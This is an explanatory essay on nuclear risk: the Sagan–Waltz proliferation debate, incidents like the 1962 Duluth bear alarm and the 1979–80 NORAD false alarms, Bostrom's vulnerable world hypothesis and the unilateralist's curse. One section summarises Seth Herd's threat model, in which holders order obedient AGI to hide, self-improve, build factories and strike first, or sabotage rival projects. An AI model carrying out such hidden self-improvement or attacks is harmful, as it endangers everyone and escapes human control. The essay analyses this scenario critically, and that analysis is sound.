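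Sagan uncovered what happened next while working on *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and he retold it in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The sabotage alarm went out to other bases in the region, but at Volk Field a wiring mistake instead set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. According to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, the pilots had heard that there would be no practice drills during the alert, so they believed the alarm was real and started their engines. A commander at Volk Field called Duluth to check, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

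The incident fits Perrow's theory well. Nobody had planned for a fence in Minnesota to be connected to a runway in Wisconsin. Pilots who hear a klaxon that means "take off now" have almost no time to ask questions, and a phone call and a car provided what little slack there was. Commanders had put the interceptors at Volk Field so that they would survive an attack, which helped meet Sagan's second requirement but made the third harder to meet.

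The details are less certain than popular versions suggest. McMullen and colleagues, writing soon after the event, put the klaxon at Duluth and mention no wiring fault. In their account, the fighter squadron could not identify the signal and prepared to launch as a precaution. The squadron had aircraft at both places, which may explain why the accounts differ. The accounts agree that crews reacted to an intruder alarm as if it were an order to launch, and that the jets stopped before leaving the ground.

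The incident came close to launching armed interceptors, but it was further from starting a nuclear war. The interceptors had no mission to bomb the Soviet Union, and Sagan told Racket that there would have been "many steps to all-out nuclear war". He was more immediately worried that a pilot who thought the war had started might shoot down an American bomber. The command's history gives some support to this worry. Strategic Air Command had landed eight bombers at Duluth on 23 October without warning the airport, and the regional air defence headquarters lacked some of the route information it needed to let American bombers through safely.

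### Small arsenals and careful organizations

Waltz responded to stories like this by arguing that every nuclear country had gone through a period of crude forces and managed to control them, even when relations with its rivals were at their worst. He expected new nuclear states to have small, simple arsenals and every reason to learn how to handle them.

The United States may be a hard test of Sagan's theory on civilian control, but it is an easy one on complexity because it kept thousands of weapons ready for use. By Perrow's reasoning, ten warheads in a locked store should be much safer.

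Sagan replies that small arsenals have dangers of their own. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have only minutes to judge a warning. Secret programmes escape outside scrutiny. One UN inspector said of an Iraqi bomb design that he would not want to be around if it "fell off the edge of this desk". A leader who fears that one strike could kill him may also let his officers fire on their own judgement. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave this authority to officers who held 50 chemical warheads and 25 missiles with biological warheads. They were to launch at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad. During the war, an American air strike on an ammunition bunker near Basra caused an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington about it. The Iraqi officers did not fire, but their orders would have had them launch even if they were mistaken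 about a nuclear attack on Baghdad.

A rival school of researchers is more hopeful about large organizations. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces it to the mid-1980s, when she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began studying at Berkeley how some hazardous operations, such as flying jets off aircraft carriers, have so few accidents. Sagan gave a fair description of their position in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019): people are not perfectly rational, but a well-designed organization can make up for their weaknesses by having backups, correcting procedures after mistakes, and training everyone into a culture of safety.

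Sagan doubts all of these methods. Backups can hide faults, blame discourages honest reporting, and a strong culture can turn into contempt for critics and lead to cover-ups. Learning from mistakes is especially hard with nuclear weapons because a nuclear command, unlike a carrier's crew that can study a crash, has to learn from near misses, which are the easiest incidents to hide or forget. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) also argues that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

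The records from 1962 support both sides. McMullen and colleagues report that the bear led to changes in Duluth's klaxon system, and that the emergency caused only one minor aircraft accident in the whole region. That is a very good record for crews flying nuclear weapons from improvised bases. But during an exercise that May, pilots at one spare airfield in Michigan had crossed more than a mile of unlit taxiway, and the lighting there was still inadequate in October. Air Force safety rules provided for a pilot to jettison a nuclear weapon in an emergency, but the joint air defence commander ordered crews to remove the cartridge that made this possible. One air division objected and had to comply, and the disagreement was still unresolved at the end of the year.

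The longer record is harder to interpret. Blair cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated at full scale. If each serious accident had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would be no explosion in 32 accidents about half the time. If the chance were 9 per cent, that would happen only about one time in twenty. Good weapon design would produce this record, but a fair amount of luck might too.

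Sagan's theory has predicted what goes wrong inside nuclear organizations better than Waltz's, but Waltz has so far been right that these failures would not end in catastrophe. Sagan called the good safety record of new nuclear states "only the lull before the storm". Some three decades after he first made the argument, none of these states is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion. His theory gives no date by which an accident should have happened, so it is hard to refute, and a government could not use it to estimate its own risk.

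### When leaders misjudge

Sagan distinguishes his argument from an older one, that leaders themselves misjudge. The political scientists Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein set it out in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Jervis stressed misperception. He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe and, because their own peaceful intentions seem obvious to them, read a frightened rival's precautions as hostile. Lebow and Stein studied leaders who felt they had to act. Because the alternatives look unbearable, such leaders may persuade themselves that a risky plan will work.

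Lebow's example was the Falklands War. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers, who faced unrest at home, seized the islands from Britain, a nuclear power, believing it would not fight for them. The British government had not expected an invasion. After the seizure, neither government could easily back down. Stein showed that Egypt's leaders attacked Israel in 1973 because they found the existing situation intolerable, and that they planned a limited war to allow for Israel's military superiority.

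These cases don't fit the simple model of deterrence, in which a ruler compares attacking with staying at peace and would lose nothing by staying at peace. A ruler who expects to lose power if he does nothing will accept much more risk. Threatening him more strongly may make an attack more likely if it convinces him that time is running out.

Lebow's evidence includes mistakes made by a British cabinet, so Waltz does not answer him by accusing people who feared nuclear weapons in the Third World of treating its leaders as "lesser breeds without the law". A better reply is that Argentina's rulers were risking islands and ships. The psychologists' evidence leaves little doubt that leaders deceive themselves about losses of that size, but there is much less evidence about whether they would do so when they could lose their capital.

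### Threats that leave something to chance

Loss of control can undermine deterrence, but Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that deterrence may also depend on it. A leader's threat to start a suicidal war over a distant city is hard to believe. But he can credibly threaten to send in troops or put bombers on alert, which would raise the chance of a war that nobody chose. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving onto loose ground.

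A crisis then becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk. Suppose each government would lose 1,000 units of value in a war, and one values the disputed prize at 10 units and the other at 1. The first should give way once the chance of war passes one in a hundred, and the second once it passes one in a thousand. If each knew the other's limit, the second would yield at once. Since neither does, they may increase the danger step by step until one gives in.

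Even if every government behaves rationally, the danger adds up from one crisis to the next. Rational leaders take risks on purpose in these crises, so more careful reasoning would not remove the danger.

The strategy also assumes that leaders know roughly how much risk they are running, and Sagan's evidence is most damaging to this assumption. A president who ordered an alert in 1962 might have thought he was accepting a small, deliberate risk. Nobody had told him what the officers at Malmstrom had done to their missiles, so he could not have allowed for it.

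Waltz's position is also awkward, because he needed nuclear weapons to be under firm enough control to prevent accidents but relied on leaders' fear that "events spiral out of control". Both can be true if the chance of losing control is large enough to frighten leaders but small enough to accept. But then better locks and clearer orders would weaken threats that depend on this fear, even as they made the weapons safer, and neither Waltz nor Schelling had a way to measure whether the remaining risk was small enough.

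## The case that more holders mean an eventual failure

Waltz and Sagan argued mainly about how well one government can control its own arsenal. Another argument is about the number of holders, meaning actors able to use the technology, whether states, companies or individuals. Even if each holder is very reliable, with only a small chance of causing a catastrophe, adding holders may make it likely that one of them eventually will.

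### Adding up the risk

Suppose each of N holders has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none does is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for risk accumulated over years.

The table uses an illustrative value of 0.1 per cent for p. The last column gives the risk each holder could pose if the total had to stay at 1 per cent a year.

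| Holders | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe if p = 0.1% | Largest p that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | about 1 in 900 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Who gets the technology can matter as much as how many do, because holders differ and the worst of them can account for most of the danger. If eight holders each pose a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent and a ninth poses 1 per cent, the total is about 1.1 per cent. A tenth holder as careful as the first eight would hardly change that total, but one as careless as the ninth would nearly double it.

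### Where independence fails

Holders' failures are often linked. A nuclear war usually involves at least two nuclear states, and holders who copy the same faulty design may all fail for the same reason. For a given p, such links lower the yearly chance of at least one failure, because more of the failures fall in the same year. If 100 holders always failed together or not at all, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if they failed independently, but any failure would involve all of them. The risk would be highest, at 10 per cent, if no two holders ever failed in the same year, so the figure for independent failures is close to the maximum.

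More importantly, p itself may change as the number of holders grows. Waltz would expect it to fall, because each new nuclear state gives its rivals another reason for caution. But if the number of holders doubles from nine to 18, each would have to become half as dangerous to keep the total risk the same.

There are also reasons to expect p to rise. If the danger comes from quarrels between holders, it depends on the number of pairs, which grows faster than the number of holders. Nine states form 36 pairs, and 18 states form 153. Doubling the number of states would therefore roughly quadruple the risk if every pair were equally dangerous. The real increase would be smaller because most pairs have no serious quarrel, but a new nuclear state usually has at least one rival in mind. One attack can also inspire imitators, and where striking first brings an advantage, each holder has reason to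 fear the others.

So the argument from numbers can hold even if the holders' risks aren't independent, as long as the risk per holder falls more slowly than the number of holders rises. Nine governments that watch each other closely might become more careful as a tenth joins them, but a million people who have never heard of one another seem much less likely to.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which a technology has very many holders. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

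Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough.

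Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. The government could have closed every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method on their own. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and shot people who kept them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has broken down so far that nobody can assemble a bomb.

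Nearly everyone in this world would still show restraint, but a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that the group includes more than one person in a million. Because threats do not stop such people, he concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every culprit.

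By the same formula, if one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and the technology reaches people at random, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a thousand users include a member. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a million users and to nearly 100 per cent with ten million. The one-in-a-million figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, though, and someone who wants to destroy a city may lack the patience or skill to do it.

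Bostrom's definition therefore includes how much skill the task takes. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities might survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilization to be destroyed within a few years, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought weapons of mass destruction.

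Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

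It also covers dangers that need very few holders. In the "safe first strike" scenario, only large states can make nuclear weapons, but submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither side could retaliate after a first strike, so even ordinary leaders who want to live would have a reason to attack. A safe first strike removes the reason for restraint from every holder at once, while adding holders raises the chance that one of them cannot be deterred.

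The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the real world is moving towards easy nukes. Many people say that guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he has yet to see a data series showing this. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy designed around very unlikely extremes may turn out badly. His demand for data is fair where harm has grown gradually, but less useful against a sudden discovery like the one in Bostrom's example, which would not show up in a trend beforehand.

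### The remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that prevents attacks, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help only a little. Stopping all invention would be ruinous, but governments can discourage particular lines of work. He suggests avoiding research into laser methods of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not justify making a bomb easier to build.

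Bostrom estimates that changing enough people's motives to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology. It might take thousands, or just one. Halving a group reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number required could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the group would make the difference in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

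Denying access to a technology can delay its spread while it is still hard to use. For example, laboratories can screen their staff, and a few closely monitored companies can make DNA to order so that customers do not need their own machines. But Bostrom points out that denial fails once the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries are in his story.

That leaves policing and world governance. He describes one form the policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the price fell to about $140 a person each year, he reckons, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The world would need global governance as well, because a single state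 that refused to watch its citizens could shelter the person who releases a pathogen. Global governance would also deal with the safe first strike, by ordering states to dismantle their weapons and inspecting them as intrusively as necessary.

Bostrom sets out the main objection himself. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority hunt down people who live differently. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold there, people might never get to try an alternative. He says there are weighty arguments on both sides and doesn't judge which side is stronger.

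The argument from numbers also applies to the holders of his remedy. If 193 states each ran such a system, and each system had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance of at least one doing so in any given year would be about 18 per cent. A captured system would oppress only one country, which is far less than the end of civilization, but its people might never be able to free themselves. A single world system would have only one holder, but would put everyone at that holder's mercy. Intrusive policing might even enlarge the apocalyptic residual by radicalizing otherwise harmless people.

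Governments could avoid some of the dangers of surveillance by waiting until a threat is plain. But Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while there might be only days of warning. He suggests building the capability in advance and leaving most of it unused, but accepts that this would make oppression more likely. Since the dangers of surveillance are familiar and an easy route to mass destruction is still hypothetical, the case for narrow controls on laboratories and materials is, for now, much stronger than the case for making everyone wear a camera.

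### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people who want to do harm or do not mind doing it. Having more actors can also be dangerous when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but each may misjudge its value, so the actor who most overrates the step decides for everyone.

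Suppose the true value of the step is −1, so it would do harm. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error of more than +1, which has a probability of 16 per cent. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. With ten, it is 82 per cent.

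Everyone in this example is rational and cares about the common good, and each is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it. If they averaged their estimates, they would usually get the right answer, and a larger group would get it more often. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from the true value in a larger group. The true value is −1, but on average the highest of five estimates is about +0.16, and the highest of ten is about +0.54.

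Honest experts can make errors of this kind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the risk of a German bomb outweighed the danger and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. In 1954, American scientists expected a test bomb called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. According to Bostrom, it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

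The curse applies most directly to releasing something, such as a dangerous research result or a modified organism. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They were not trying to help anyone build a bomb, so a theory of deterrence that covers only aggressors would not have accounted for them.

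The actors can reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about the range of possible values, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1 instead of zero. In the example with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the true value were +1, at least one of the four would still act 94 per cent of the time. A majority vote would also help, reducing the chance of a mistake among five actors from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until they agreed on guidelines in 1975.

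Both methods require cooperation. Each actor has to recognize the situation, and a vote also requires each one to know who else could act and to accept the result if it loses. Nine governments can at least find each other, but a thousand laboratories may not know that the others are considering the same step, and discussing it may spread the dangerous information.

History gives some support to people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with clearance presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, relies on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies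 may have discouraged independent action too much. A simpler answer for catastrophic technologies is that a society can gain from a hundred rash experiments if it survives the failures, but one failure that it cannot recover from may outweigh all the gains.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block a good step. If ten governments must all ratify a treaty with a true value of +1, and they judge it with the same errors as before, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. More holders therefore make a harmful act more likely and a unanimous agreement to prevent it less likely. This weakens the case for global governance by consent, unless the agreement can take effect without every government ratifying it.

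### When striking first pays

Seth Herd applies the argument from numbers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. Many researchers worry that such a system would pursue its own goals. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) supposes that researchers solve this problem and that AI reliably follows orders, then asks whose orders it would follow.

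He expects the leaders of AI projects to build systems that obey them, partly because they like power and partly because obedience is easier to achieve than a commitment to the good of humanity. The first group to succeed could try to stop everyone else from building AGI, which he calls a pivotal act. But if AI improves gradually, the group would have to sabotage rival projects and monitor the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody tries, the number of holders grows, and soon each has an AI that can improve itself.

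At that point any holder could tell the AI to hide, build factories, make itself more capable and attack. Herd thinks the first to do so would probably win. The most ruthless holder is likely to act first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most extreme member of the group, but here that member is the most ruthless rather than the most optimistic.

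Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do. His conclusion can follow even if leaders prefer peace. Suppose a leader values peace at 100, winning by a first strike at 90 and being struck at 0. She should still attack if she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that someone else will attack first. With nine holders, she reaches that point when each of the other eight has a 1.3 per cent chance of attacking. With 100 holders, 0.11 per cent is enough. As the number of holders grows, peaceful leaders need more trust in each other to stay peaceful. Second-strike capability solves this problem for nuclear states by making a first strike worth almost nothing.

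Commenters on the post raised three objections. One was that more holders would strengthen deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, because an aggressor would face a natural coalition of everyone who wants to survive. Herd granted that adding nuclear states might make retaliation more certain, but replied that an AI attack could be too subtle for others to answer in time, and that a holder whose AI can build everything it needs does not need allies. The coalition can deter an attack only if its members can detect it early, identify the attacker and keep enough of their own forces to respond. Herd accepted that universal surveillance might prevent hostile attempts indefinitely, so his answer is much like Bostrom's.

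Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage, because even if biotechnology favours them, other fields may not. Herd's post cites Eli Tyre's argument that attackers choose the field, so they will look for whatever is cheap, quiet and hard to defend against. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of securing each of 20 independent routes, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would remain open. An attacker would still have to find the opening, and the defenders may have far more computing power between them. Neither side can settle who has the advantage by reasoning alone, since it depends on weapons and defences that nobody has built.

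The most damaging objection is that the argument contradicts itself. If whoever attacks first wins, then the first group to build AGI could have won too, and its victory would have been the pivotal act that Herd considers too difficult. If a pivotal act is too difficult, a later attacker could not stop new rivals from appearing either. Herd answered that the first group might be able to win but be too cautious to risk the bloodshed, and that a later, worse group might then attack. This removes the contradiction, but the argument now depends on a guess about what the first group will be willing to do. Herd has since changed that guess. In an edit to the post, he says that the first groups will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if it is risky.

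After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive a handful of such systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He later drafted advice to the White House in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, hoping that the United States would slow the spread of AGI, preferably together with China. A few holders could more easily know and trust each other. But everyone else would depend on the restraint of two or three governments, which would have to monitor the rest of the world to keep the number of holders from growing.

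## False alarms of nuclear attack

In Herd's scenario, a peaceful leader attacks because she expects someone else to attack first. A false alarm can create the same expectation even when no rival has decided to attack. The dispute over near-misses centers on four false alarms, two in the United States (November 1979 and June 1980), one in the Soviet Union (September 1983) and one in Russia (January 1995). Nobody launched a weapon in response, but critics and defenders of deterrence disagree about how many things would have had to go differently for someone to do so.

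### How a rational leader could launch in error

A false alarm is most dangerous to a government that may launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes how the US Air Force planned for this in the late 1950s, when it wanted long-range missiles that could launch within minutes. Such missiles can escape destruction on the ground, but the leader has to decide whether to fire them based on sensor data.

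Suppose a leader is warned of a nuclear attack. If she waits, her country suffers 100 units of harm if the attack is real and none if it is not. If she strikes first, it suffers 70 either way, because her strike would destroy some of the enemy's weapons and the enemy would fire back with the rest. She therefore does better by striking whenever she thinks the probability of an attack is above 70 per cent.

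Her sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In calm times, she puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent. Out of 100,000 such occasions, 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, would be real, so she waits.

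In a severe crisis, the leader might put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent before any alarm sounds. Out of 1,000 such occasions, the sensor would detect 198 of the 200 attacks and give eight false alarms. Since 96 per cent of the alarms would be real, she would strike whenever one sounded. In eight of the 206 cases, she would start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm, even though her reasoning was sound and the sensor was as accurate as before.

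Defenders of deterrence reply that 70 is too low a cost for striking first. If the enemy has second-strike capability, striking first hardly reduces the damage a leader's country will suffer. Suppose striking first costs 98. She should then strike only if she is more than 98 per cent sure that an attack is coming, so she waits even in the crisis. If her country also has second-strike capability, she can wait and still retaliate.

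| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | If striking first costs 70 | If striking first costs 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1% | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| Crisis | 20% | 96% | Strike | Wait |
| Crisis, but a second sensor detects nothing | 20% | 20% | Wait | Wait |

The last row shows the value of a cross-check. If a second sensor is equally good and fails independently of the first, its silence exactly cancels the evidence from the first sensor's alarm. The cross-check adds nothing if one fault can affect both sensors.

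Survivable forces make a large difference in this model. When striking first carries a loss of 70, one alarm leads the leader to strike if she already put the chance of an attack above about 2.3 per cent. With a loss of 98, that threshold rises to about 33 per cent. But a leader who is already convinced that war is coming may still strike. The model also includes only her own country's losses, so the people she would kill by mistake do not affect her decision.

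### The exercise data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs the missile warning centre in Colorado. The count reached 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the attack looked convincing because the missiles appeared to be heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as planners expected in a real war. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command received the same picture.

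Popular accounts, including those by UPI (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, blame the false alarm on someone who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused this, and he later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of money.

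The best evidence about the response is a report from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, bypassing NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there saw that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its formal assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

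In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing a top-secret report to a president who could check it, so his version is more credible than later retellings.

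Brown's explanation of the cause is weaker. Notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of declassified records, quote Deputy National Security Adviser David Aaron as complaining that it was "not possible to figure out what happened" from Brown's report. Carter wrote on his copy that the alarm was a serious mistake and that Brown should have told him about it immediately.

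Whether it is alarming that Carter wasn't told about the alert depends on what one thinks the president's role is. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that he was concerned nobody had told Carter or other senior officials. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign, but Carter had made much the same complaint. On the other hand, telling a president about an attack that officers already doubt would push him towards a decision he doesn't need to make.

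In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the three stages of the American procedure. Duty officers first held a missile display conference to examine unusual data. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference brought in the president. The alarm of November 1979 reached the second stage. A launch would still have required a missile attack conference, an order from the president, and crews who received the order and carried it out.

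Officers did not always follow the stages exactly. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) says the rules called for a more urgent conference, which would have included Brown and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The duty officers considered it but held a threat assessment conference instead. The radar had detected a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told Brzezinski the call was "chilling" and had left him wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

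Procedure was the main reason officers recognized the November 1979 alarm as false. SAC and the Pentagon had their own lines to the sensors, so nobody needed unusual insight to see that NORAD's display was wrong. This cross-check would have been much less useful if the simulation had entered the sensor data instead of the display.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens looked normal, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

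At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape a real attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

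Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack and differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference had its own checklist, so the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), includes a chronology indicating that the episode lasted about half an hour.

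One of the most famous false-alarm stories probably dates from this night. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. He had not woken his wife because he assumed everyone would be dead in half an hour. Gates dated the story to November 1979, as does Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), but another version of the same article, Kimball (2019), gives the date as 3 June 1980.

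The June date fits better. The hour is right, and Odom later wrote that he had monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie". A chip turning zeros into twos could also produce a count of 2,200, but not one of 250. If June is correct, the story is less frightening as evidence about the warning system, because duty officers had concluded that the data were false before they called the conference. Brzezinski's part in it is still frightening, because he apparently believed in the attack for longer than they did and was ready to recommend retaliation.

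A smaller version of the error had appeared on 28 May. The error returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that officers resolved this alarm without a threat assessment conference. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers.

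These repairs support the idea that organizations learn, but they came late. In November 1979 Brown had told Carter that the events of that day gave considerable reassurance about the system. NORAD had already requested a separate test centre, but one did not open until September 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers for wider failings in the system.

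Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) similarly argues that in such incidents the safeguards worked and the people involved were prudent. Both judgements fit the records of that night. No missile attack conference had ever taken place, and starting a bomber's engines does not send it to attack.

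Sagan objects that officers would have found the data harder to dismiss if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely the first was. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 display conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. If those detections were spread randomly over the 18 months, the chance that one would fall within any particular half-hour was about one in 180. The chance of serious confusion was lower, because most detections were quickly explained and a single unrelated launch would not have matched the chip's random numbers.

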